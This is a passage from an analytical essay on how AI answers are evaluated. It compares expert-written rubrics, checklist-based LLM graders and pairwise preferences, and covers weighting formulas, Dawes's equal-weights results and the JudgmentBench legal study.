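*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 615 questions from business school cases. One language model turned the instructor's solution for each question into a checklist, and another graded answers against that checklist. To check the method, three people with experience of grading business cases judged the same ten answers. Each wrote their own checklist before seeing an answer or the automatic checklist.

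The checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, with a "mean pairwise difference" of 3.6 criteria. Patel and colleagues explain this difference as variation in "rubric lengths", so it appears to compare only the number of criteria on each list, not how many criteria two experts agreed on. Two lists of ten criteria with nothing in common would have a difference of 0, and two lists with the same content would have a difference of 3 if one expert had split a single criterion into four.

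The figure therefore doesn't show whether the experts agreed about what a good answer needs. That would require matching the criteria on the two lists. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *RubricBench* to compare checklists written by models with reference checklists written by people. They calculate recall, the share of the reference criteria that match something on the model's list, and precision, the share of the model's criteria that match a reference criterion. They combine the two in an F1 score, the measure used earlier for overlapping error spans.

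Suppose one expert writes 10 criteria, another writes 12, and four match. The lists are similar in length, but measured against the first list, the second has a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.36. Patel and colleagues don't report a measure of overlap like this for their three experts.

The scores give some indirect evidence. Three experts graded each of ten answers, each using their own checklist. Of the 30 pairs of scores for the same answer, 14 (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. The scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

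These gaps could come from different checklists or from different judgements about whether the answer met a criterion, and the study can't separate the two. But the choice of criteria could account for much of the gaps. Suppose a case raises 20 criteria that an expert might reasonably put on a checklist, and an answer meets 14 of them. If two experts each choose ten criteria at random and judge every one perfectly, their scores will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about 31% of the time.

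Experts who started from nothing would probably differ more. The three in this study could all read the instructor's solution while they wrote.

The experts rarely regarded the differences as mistakes. After seeing the automatic checklist, they could call it strongly aligned with their own, "divergent but valid", or divergent and invalid. They chose one of the first two options 96% of the time. Patel and colleagues give only the combined figure, so most of the checklists could have been divergent but valid. If several different checklists are valid for one question, a developer who picks one settles a disagreement by choosing a side, as the rival view predicts.

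Some projects settle disagreements over criteria before publishing. In RubricBench, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt. A senior reviewer then merged the lists, kept only the criteria with consensus, and removed those that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many criteria were removed, which would have been a direct measure of how often the annotators disagreed. The criteria left after this process are probably ones that most good answers already meet.

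RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers from several areas, including chat and coding. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks with human-written criteria, such as ProfBench (2025) and HealthBench, cover only particular domains. They tested how well language models picked the answer people had preferred, and found a 27% gap in accuracy between models that used the human checklists and models that wrote their own. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, because they had selected pairs in which the worse answer often looked better on the surface, but it shows how much the verdict can depend on who wrote the criteria.

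### Splitting the question for an automated grader

Several studies have tested whether narrower questions bring a language model's judgements closer to people's. A model's agreement with people differs from people's agreement with each other, because a model can match the average rater well even when the raters disagree.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall scores with separate ones on two kinds of task, again using Kendall's tau. On one set of school essays, tau between GPT-4o's and people's overall scores was 0.437. When GPT-4o scored five traits instead, tau between its scores and people's for the quality of the ideas was 0.464.

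The best of the five traits gave a small improvement, and the other four ranged from 0.388 to 0.455. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, the overall score had a tau of 0.576, and all five traits were lower.

The other task uses InfoBench, a dataset that is closer to a checklist because each instruction comes with its own yes/no questions. Three experts judged five models' answers to 50 instructions, using both these questions and an overall score from 1 to 5. Huynh and colleagues tried asking the model all the yes/no questions in one request and asking each one separately.

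| Grader | Overall score | Yes/no questions in one request | Yes/no questions asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 |

Putting the questions in one request made the models answer "yes" too often. Asking them separately removed most of the gap between the checklist and the overall score, but the checklist still did no better. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting every "yes" equally may be part of the reason, since some requirements matter more than others. Five-point scores and yes/no answers also produce different numbers of ties, which affects tau, so the small gaps that remain may not mean much.

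The experts' overall scores also had a tau of only 0.534 with the share of yes/no questions that they thought the answer had passed. They often did not give the higher score to the answer that met more of the listed requirements.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested open models on three sets of student essays. The best model's agreement with people, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.601 for one overall score, 0.414 for three traits and 0.321 for six. Each figure comes from a different set of essays, and the overall score also uses a different scale, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of traits alone.

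The model's strictness may explain part of the decline. Its scores averaged 0.05 points below the human scores for the overall score, 0.19 below for the three traits and 0.66 below for the six. Quadratic-weighted kappa falls when one rater is consistently harsher, even if both rank the essays in the same order. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating this offset from a small set of human scores and correcting for it.

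They also compared prompts that only named the traits with prompts that included a full description of each score. The full descriptions raised the best model's agreement with human raters on the overall score from 0.533 to 0.601, but lowered it from 0.414 to 0.394 on the three traits and from 0.321 to 0.235 on the six.

These experiments used older models. In EuroExec, the newer DeepSeek v4-Pro had a tau with individual human graders of 0.51 on checklists and 0.47 on preferences. Both figures are higher than those for two human graders, though the advantage for checklists is smaller. Arnal and colleagues think the higher figures are misleading, because DeepSeek exaggerates the differences between good and bad systems, which strengthens the correlation. DeepSeek gave Mistral Large, the weakest model, 27.2% on the checklists, compared with 37.8% from people.

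### When strong answers meet most of the criteria

In Patel and colleagues' benchmark, answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, and answers from GPT-5.4 met 87.2%. Each model met every criterion on nearly half of the questions. If these perfect scores were independent, both models would get one on about 24% of the questions. The real share is probably higher, because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. When both answers meet every criterion, a judge can't use the checklist to tell which is better.

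Claude Fable 5, a much larger model, scored 88.0%, about the same as Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that its developer may have concentrated on software engineering. Another possibility is that these checklists leave little room for a better answer to score higher. On another set of business questions, EuroExec's human graders saw a clear difference between Fable 5 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, ranking Fable 5 first on 49.5% of questions and Opus 4.8 first on 9.4%.

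Small differences near the top also depend on the grader. Patel and colleagues had three language models apply the same checklists to answers from Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges all ranked the models in the same order over the whole benchmark, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions. Averaging over 615 questions hides this disagreement. That is fine for a leaderboard, but a reward model learns from verdicts on single prompts.

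A checklist also covers only the faults its author thought of. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their graders don't look for false or unsupported statements outside the listed criteria, so an answer that meets every criterion and also invents a sales figure gets full marks. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows criteria with negative weights, which subtract points for a named fault, but the checklist's author still has to anticipate the fault.

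Authors could solve this by reading the answers before they write the criteria, then asking about the differences between two strong answers, such as the invented figure. RubricBench forbids reading the answers first, because an author who has already decided which answer is better could choose criteria that favor it.

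## Combining attributes into one verdict

Raters using a rubric make several judgements of each answer, but they need a single verdict to choose between two answers. The third premise of the argument for decomposition is that raters will agree on the verdict when their narrow judgements are combined. Whether they do depends on what they originally disagreed about.

### What a fixed formula removes

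Suppose that rater $i$ compares answers A and B. Let $d_k$ be the real difference between them on attribute $k$, positive if A is better. The rater misjudges this difference by an error $e_{ik}$ and gives the attribute a weight $w_{ik}$. The rater's verdict is

$$V_i = \sum_k w_{ik}(d_k + e_{ik}) + m_i$$

where $m_i$ covers everything the rater cares about that the rubric omits, such as a well-chosen example. The rater prefers A if $V_i$ is positive and B if it is negative. The gap between two raters' verdicts then has three parts:

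$$V_1 - V_2 = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{1k}-w_{2k})\,d_k}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{1k}e_{1k}-w_{2k}e_{2k})}_{\text{errors}} + \underbrace{(m_1-m_2)}_{\text{omissions}}$$

| Source of disagreement | Raters score attributes separately | A fixed formula then combines the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No change | Disappears, because the developer sets one weight for everyone |
| Errors | Should shrink, because raters attend to each attribute in turn | Remains, though independent errors partly cancel in the total |
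| Omissions | No change | Disappears from the record, though raters still care about them |

With one weight $w_k$ per attribute for everybody, two raters' computed verdicts differ only by

$$\sum_k w_k(e_{1k}-e_{2k})$$

High agreement between computed verdicts shows that the raters judged the attributes consistently, but not that they would have chosen the same answer. EuroExec's graders sometimes preferred the answer they had given the lower checklist score, perhaps because they weighted the attributes differently or valued qualities the checklist omitted.

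In a weighted sum, strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another, but some raters would never accept a false claim in exchange for brevity. A weighted sum can still represent a strict order of priorities if the weights are steep enough. With three attributes on a 0–4 scale, weights of 25, 5 and 1 are steep enough, because a one-point lead on the most important attribute adds 25 points and the other two together can add at most 24. Nvidia's rule that each criterion outweighs the ones below it can therefore be expressed as a set of weights.

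### Identical scores, opposite verdicts

In this example, two raters each score two strong answers from 0 to 4 on every attribute, where higher is better. The raters enter identical scores.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Concision | Rater 1's total | Rater 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.65 | 3.80 |
| Rater 1's weights | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | | |
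| Rater 2's weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |

Rater 1 prefers A and rater 2 prefers B. They both consider correctness the most important attribute and give it half the total weight, but it has no effect on the result because the answers tie on it. A leads by one point on completeness and B leads by two points on concision, so A wins only if

$$\frac{w_{\text{completeness}}}{w_{\text{concision}}} > 2$$

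Rater 1's ratio is 2.33 and rater 2's is 0.67. In general, when two answers differ on only two attributes, the tipping ratio is B's lead on one divided by A's lead on the other. Rater 1's ratio is so close to the tipping ratio that moving 0.02 of the weight from completeness to concision would change that rater's choice to B.

How often this matters depends on how much raters' weights vary. If every way of dividing the weight among the three attributes were equally likely, a third of raters would prefer A and two thirds would prefer B. Two raters chosen at random would then pick the same winner only 56% of the time, even though they gave identical attribute scores.

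### When all weights give the same verdict

Raters with different weights will always agree if one answer is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If every $d_k$ is zero or positive and at least one is positive, then for any positive weights the same is true of the terms $w_k d_k$, so their sum is positive and A wins.

If A leads on one attribute and B leads on another, a rater who puts nearly all the weight on one of those attributes will prefer the answer that leads on it. So every set of positive weights gives the same winner only if one answer is never behind and leads on at least one attribute.

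Weak answers often lose in this way because a serious mistake tends to make an answer less correct, less complete and less helpful at once. Strong answers seldom do, because they tend to tie on basic qualities such as correctness, which leaves attributes that conflict, such as completeness and concision. Two answers that are about equally good overall also usually have different strengths. If their totals are the same under some set of positive weights, either their scores are identical or each answer scores higher on at least one attribute.

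Even without trade-offs between attributes, one answer would rarely lead on all of them. If five attributes were each equally likely to favor either answer, independently of the others, one answer would lead on all five for only one pair in 16.

The result also requires raters to agree on which direction of each attribute is better. Calling an attribute "concision" and giving it a positive weight assumes that shorter is better, but a rater who wants background would give it a negative weight, and an answer that leads on every attribute could then lose. Verbosity in the song example had the same problem.

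### Adding up criteria cancels noise

Adding up several judgements, unlike making one overall judgement, also lets a rater's errors partly cancel, because a rater who is too harsh on one criterion may be too generous on another. The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier for the reliability of an average over several raters, also gives the reliability of a total over several criteria. Five criteria with a reliability of 0.4 each give a total with a reliability of 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77. So raters who agree poorly on each criterion could agree fairly well on the total.

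The formula assumes that all the criteria measure one thing and that a rater's errors on them are unrelated. Suppose instead that the true scores on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, with the errors still unrelated. If each of $k$ criteria has reliability $r$, the reliability of the total becomes

$$R = \frac{r\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{r\,[1+(k-1)\rho] + 1 - r}$$

If the criteria's true scores have a correlation of 1, this is the Spearman-Brown formula. If the correlation is 0, the total of the five criteria has a reliability of 0.40, the same as each criterion alone. At a correlation of −0.1, reliability falls to 0.29 because real differences between answers partly cancel, as errors do. If more complete strong answers tend to be less concise, adding the two scores may remove much of the difference between them.

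Noise cancels best when a rubric's criteria overlap, but Chen and colleagues hold that the criteria should be independent. Independent criteria avoid counting the same quality twice.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to check the effect on real ratings. The study used 631 German-language student responses to four economics tasks and four medicine tasks, such as giving arguments for and against using personalized nudging to save energy. Two to five trained raters scored each response. Most criteria were yes/no questions, and a formula averaged them into a total.

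The table compares the raters' agreement on the total with their average agreement on the separate criteria, both measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The averages and the Spearman-Brown predictions were calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Number of criteria | Average agreement on a criterion | Spearman-Brown prediction | Actual agreement on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 6 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
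| Pilot strike | 5 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Startup | 6 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 6 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Breathing | 15 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Eye | 11 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Circulation | 19 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Middle ear | 19 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Agreement on the total was higher than the average for the parts but lower than the prediction on all eight tasks. It was also higher than agreement on 63 of the 87 individual criteria and tied with one. The 23 criteria with higher agreement than the total were all in medicine, and many of them are about whether the student named a specific treatment or complication. On three of those 23, the raters seem to have given every response the same score.

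The totals may fall short of the prediction because the criteria measure different things. A rater's errors may also go in the same direction on several criteria, as with the halo effect, so they don't cancel. A 2023 analysis by Xiao and others found that one judge's ratings for coherence and relevance can correlate with each other as strongly as different judges' ratings for the same quality do.

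Baumartz and colleagues conclude that raters disagree about individual criteria but agree more on a "holistic assessment". But the raters never gave an overall assessment; the total was calculated from their criterion scores, with the same weights for everyone. The higher agreement therefore shows that noise in the criterion scores cancels when they are combined. It leaves open whether the raters would have agreed on which response was better.

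Some of the agreement also comes from very weak responses. At least one response to every task was blank, and a rater who decided that a student had made no serious attempt gave the lowest score on every criterion. Raters judged 94% of responses to be serious attempts, but the rest still make the criteria rise and fall together, which is when adding them helps most. A set of strong answers would have no such failures.

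The middle-ear task had the highest agreement on the total. But when the raters judged whether a response identified the most likely diagnosis, their alpha was only 0.12, and they were unanimous on 27.5% of responses. A doctor might consider the diagnosis the most important item, but it is one of 19 in the average, so disagreement about it hardly lowers agreement on the total.

### Equal weights

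Equal weighting has a well-known defence in psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights were fitted to the outcome, and "improper" if they were chosen another way, such as by intuition or at random.

The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes in five studies. Each random weight had the right sign but a random size, and the correlations for random weights are averages over 10,000 sets. Researchers tested the fitted weights on cases not used to fit them.

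| What people predicted | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
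| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the judges in every study, and fitted weights did clearly better than equal ones only in the study of 861 psychiatric patients. Dawes notes that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per variable to outperform equal ones.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one of his examples, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but the coded features did when a statistical model combined them. If judges of AI answers have the same weakness, a formula applied to their attribute scores could be more accurate than their overall preferences.

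He also describes replacing judges with a formula that uses the weights implied by their own past judgements. The formula predicted better than the judges in all five studies. But weights taken from the judges did no better overall than random weights with the right signs, so the gain presumably came from applying weights consistently rather than from the judges' views on what mattered most.

Weights matter so little in these studies because totals with different weights usually rank cases similarly. In Dawes's example, two measures X and Y are uncorrelated, yet the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. He adds that weights seem to matter this little only if the measures aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y have the same spread and a correlation of $c$, the correlation between these totals is $(4+5c)/(5+4c)$. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a normal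 distribution.

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the totals | Pairs that both totals rank the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.80 is high enough for many purposes, but the two totals still put about one pair in five in opposite orders. Dawes was mostly concerned with ranking whole groups of applicants or patients, whereas a rater of AI answers has to choose between two that may be almost equally good. When one answer is better on some attributes and the other is better on the rest, an arbitrary choice of weights can decide the verdict.

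Dawes's studies also had a measurable outcome, such as grades, for testing the weights. He argues for equal weights even when no such outcome exists, as with an applicant's eventual professional fulfilment. Often there is no measurable outcome for the quality of an AI answer either, so nobody can test whether equal weights are better than a rater's own judgement. In those cases, his results support equal weights only by analogy.

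Equal weights can also settle a dispute about values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, which they said would stop an armed person more effectively. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about specific bullets until two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had policymakers and ballistics experts answer separate questions. The policymakers chose the qualities to judge: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the three qualities equally, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet.

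This worked partly because the winning bullet was better than the standard one on all three qualities, so anyone who gave each quality a positive weight had a reason to accept the change. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were not inferior to some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have chosen one of the eight. The ratings alone could eliminate the rest, but choosing among those eight required weights. Comparing strong answers is more like choosing among the eight, because one strong answer is less likely to be better than another on every attribute.

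*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a blog post named after Dawes's paper, suggests a compromise that its author hadn't tried, in which weights only have to be close to equal, such as normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If raters' weights varied only that much, about 99% of raters would prefer answer B in the example above. Disagreement about weights is a serious problem only if raters' weights differ by much more than this.

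### Weights fitted to each rater

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, tried to learn how each annotator combines attributes instead of imposing one formula. They had 24 professional annotators judge conversations between users and AI systems about Microsoft's cloud service. Each annotator answered eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and rated from 1 to 4 how satisfied the user would be. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict each annotator's satisfaction rating, with some parameters shared by all annotators and others specific to one.

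The network usually took a language model's answers to the questions as input. To find out how much of a judge's verdict the rubric could explain, the researchers also gave the network the human answers. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual satisfaction ratings.

| Information used | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own attribute scores, with parameters specific to that judge | 0.611 | 0.717 |
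| The judge's own scores and shared parameters, corrected for how the judge uses the scale | 0.521 | 0.650 |
| The judge's own scores and shared parameters | 0.476 | 0.582 |
| Other judges' scores and shared parameters | 0.362 | not available |

These figures roughly show all the sources of disagreement in the model above. Replacing a judge's own attribute scores with other people's lowers the correlation from 0.476 to 0.362, so judges don't agree closely on the attribute scores. Fitting the parameters to each judge raises it from 0.476 to 0.611. A third of that gain comes from correcting for differences in how judges use the scale, such as how strict they are or how often they give top ratings. The remaining two thirds could reflect differences in what judges consider important.

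Even predictions based on a judge's own attribute scores and parameters account for only about 37% of the variation in that judge's satisfaction ratings on synthetic conversations (a correlation of 0.611), and about half on real ones. Qualities the attributes omit could explain part of the remainder. But the network may also have had too little data to learn each judge's priorities, since the average judge rated only 31 synthetic conversations.

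The size of these correlations is somewhat uncertain. Hashemi and colleagues report that the network using a language model's answers explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, which would normally imply a correlation of at least 0.87, but they report 0.401 for the same predictions on synthetic conversations. They may have calculated the two measures differently, so differences between the rows are more informative than any single figure.

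On real conversations, removing the judge-specific parameters lowered the full system's correlation from 0.350 to 0.198. No other change to the network's design had as large an effect, which is good evidence that using one formula for all judges loses information. But the researchers didn't test the system on choosing between similar answers.

A developer with 24 predicted verdicts still needs a single verdict. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a set of trusted judges, and acknowledge that an unweighted average assumes the developer wants to please them all equally. For lawyers searching for relevant documents, they suggest using the highest prediction instead, so that the lawyers review anything at least one judge would have considered relevant. A developer who fits attribute weights to each person therefore has to choose whose opinion counts instead of choosing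 the weights.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, avoid a single verdict altogether. A language model scores each answer on every attribute, and a user's preferences take the form of a target profile, such as high correctness and medium verbosity. A formula then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - t_k)^2}$$

where $s_k$ is the answer's score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target. In the two-rater example, a user who wants top scores for correctness and completeness and a concision of 3 would get answer A, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.41 for B. If the user wanted a concision of 4, the distances would be 2 and 1, and the user would get B.

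A target can represent someone who wants a medium-length answer, but a weighted sum cannot, because it always rewards either more length or less. The language model also needs to score the answers only once, and the formula can then choose for any number of users.

Adams and colleagues turned HelpSteer2 into a test of this approach. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 possible profiles. The researchers generated these profiles instead of collecting them from users, and some describe answers that hardly anyone would want, such as incorrect and incoherent ones. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model matches a given profile, but not whether a person with that profile would prefer the chosen answer, or whether people know their own profile well enough to state it.

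### Arguing about weights in the open

The best reply to the rival view is that rubrics do move disagreement into the weights, but that this is an improvement. Raters who give an overall preference also use weights, but nobody else can see them. If a developer hires different raters, the weights behind the data may change without anyone noticing. When the weights are written down, other people can question them, and a developer can change them without collecting the scores again. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that explicit criteria make the basis of an evaluation transparent.

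Dawes describes a case in which this argument persuaded a reluctant committee. In 1970, he proposed a point system for dividing fellowship cuts among departments at the University of Oregon and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee decided that making the cuts by intuition was politically and ethically impossible, and adopted such a system.

The argument is strongest when the people affected can see the weights and have some say in them, as Denver's policymakers did. AI developers often choose weights by trying many combinations and keeping the one that gives the best results. Users have no part in this, even though the weights affect what the system writes, as Wu and colleagues found when they varied the weight on relevance.

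Publishing the weights also doesn't make every dispute visible. Experts can disagree about which criteria to write, as they did for the business cases, and the weights cover only the criteria that were included. Raters can also adjust their scores to fit their own priorities. Suppose rater 2 in the example has to use rater 1's weights but still thinks B is better. Lowering A's completeness score from 4 to 3 would reduce its total from 3.70 to 3.35, below B's 3.65. The scores would then show a disagreement about completeness, when the raters disagreed about how much concision matters.

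Even with equal weights, the verdict depends on how the rubric's author divides up quality. With equal weights on the three attributes in the example, B wins by 11 points to 10. Now suppose the author splits completeness into three equally weighted criteria, covering the main points, the exceptions and the practical steps, and A scores 4 and B scores 3 on each. A then wins by 18 points to 17. The raters' opinions are the same, but completeness now counts three times.

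## Agreement and correct ranking on the same tasks

The fourth premise of the argument for decomposition is that the combined verdict is more accurate as well as more widely shared. Adding up criterion scores can bring raters' totals closer together, as it did for the German student responses, but worse answers could still get higher totals. To test accuracy, researchers need an independent way to tell which answer is better, which is hard to find for strong answers.

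### How raters can agree and be wrong

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and both always pick the longer one. They agree on every pair, and if the longer answer is on the left in half of the pairs, kappa is 1. If the longer answer is better in only 60 pairs, both raters are wrong on the other 40. A rubric that lists many points can have the same effect, because raters will agree on the count and longer answers will score higher.

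Low agreement does limit accuracy. In the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between a set of scores and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability $R$:

$$\text{validity} \le \sqrt{R}$$

Raising reliability from 0.49 to 0.81 therefore raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.90. The actual correlation can stay the same or even fall.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, describe three ways to check a method of judging.

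- **Reliability:** Researchers measure whether different raters give the same judgements. Rubrics and comparisons can both do well here, but this check cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share.
- **Outside criteria:** Researchers compare the judgements with something else that indicates quality, such as the known answer to a problem or a student's exam marks. Legal work seldom has a usable criterion, because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.
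- **Answers built to differ in quality:** Researchers deliberately produce better and worse answers, then see which method puts them in the intended order. This check depends on the "better" answers really being better.

### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

JudgmentBench uses the third check. Its creators work at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. They took 30 tasks from a private Harvey benchmark, such as redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favor or preparing questions for potential jurors. Each task came with a rubric written by one set of legal experts and reviewed by another. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria each. They award points for substance, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

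Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 answers per level for each task.

A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the differences between the answers resembled those in the work of law-firm associates. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Some other ways of varying quality gave agreement of up to 90%, but Yang and colleagues chose a harder test. This choice makes the benchmark more useful for judging strong answers, since even the weakest answers are meant to be intermediate.

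The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between formats. On one task, they scored an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer with the rubric, and on the next they compared three such answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, but no lawyer judged the same task in both formats.

Yang and colleagues measured success by win rate and rank correlation. The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which the lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level, or gave it the higher rubric score, with ties counting as half. To calculate the rank correlation, they pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, ranked the three levels and compared this ranking with the intended one. A perfect match scores 1, a swap of two neighboring levels scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1.

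| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with good ranked above intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above good | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate | 57% | 97% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Preferences did better on every measure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rates runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points.

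The time saved by comparing answers instead of scoring them depends on the number of answers. Choosing between two answers takes a lawyer about 9.5 minutes with two rubric scores, or 1.9 minutes with one comparison. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers, so at these speeds, comparing every pair among six answers takes about as long as scoring all six.

### What pooling adds

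The rank correlations make the gap between the formats look larger than it is for a single lawyer. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favored the same level only 55.3% of the time. This is about what independent choices would produce, since two people who each favor the higher level with probability 0.669 will match with probability

$$0.669^2 + 0.331^2 \approx 0.557$$

The lawyers usually saw different answers from the same two levels, which would make their choices less similar.

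On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer favors the higher level with probability 0.669, a majority of the 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. If the probability is 0.542, as it was for rubric scores, that falls to about 64%. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to about 29.

Yang and colleagues note that pooling preferences from more lawyers would bring the order still closer to the intended one, provided that lawyers favor the better level on average. More rubric scores would also settle on an order, but on the one the rubric implies, which may be wrong. A developer who buys only one or two judgements per pair gets results closer to the win rates than to the pooled preferences.

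### Where the rubrics missed the best answers

Rubric scores put the excellent level above the good one on 16 of the 30 tasks, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Part of the reason is that excellent and good answers usually earn equal points on the same criterion. The researchers found that the two tied 75.7% of the time, while the excellent answer earned more points 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. On a rubric with 20 criteria, the excellent answer would lead on about 2.7 and trail on about 2.2, a difference small enough for one misjudged criterion to reverse.

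The lawyers' scores were spread over the whole range, so most answers had room to improve, whereas many answers met every criterion on the business checklists. But the rubrics mostly rewarded things that had little to do with the difference between excellent and good answers.

The researchers sorted 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. An answer with better judgement or more nuance would often earn the same points as a plainer one that covered the same material. This fits an argument in education research that criteria written in advance may miss qualities that experienced judges recognize but find hard to list. Yang and colleagues trace the argument to Royce Sadler (2009), among others.

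Each task had only one rubric, so the results can't show that rubrics in general have this weakness. Another author might have written criteria that separate these answers better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Deductions caused a separate problem for GPT-5.4, which scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
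|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers earned the most points before deductions but had the lowest total. GPT-5.4 scored them above the good answers on only 23% of tasks, or 57% when deductions were ignored. Ignoring deductions did not change this comparison for the human scores.

This may be because GPT-5.4 was instructed to count every instance of a fault, and the excellent answers were much longer. At one fault per 500 words, a 2,000-word answer loses twice as many points as a 1,000-word answer. But the excellent answers may also have contained more mistakes, since a model that tries to be deep and nuanced makes more claims, and some of them could be false. In that case the deductions would be fair, and the intended order would be less reliable than it looks.

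Seven other model judges also recovered the intended order better with preferences than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest win rate with preferences, at 89.0%, compared with 46.5% with rubrics. It belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, so it may apply a similar standard for "excellent".

### Length and the intended order

In the original comparisons, the answer from the higher level was longer 99.3% of the time. A typical excellent answer was twice as long as an intermediate one. A judge who always picked the longer answer would therefore have done better on this benchmark than any of the lawyers or models did on average.

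Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length with 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged. They kept the excellent answer and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a new, longer version of the other one. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. The same lawyers then judged the new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs and 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

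The researchers estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let $L$ be the advantage that an answer gets from being longer, and $Q$ the advantage that the excellent answer has for other reasons:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

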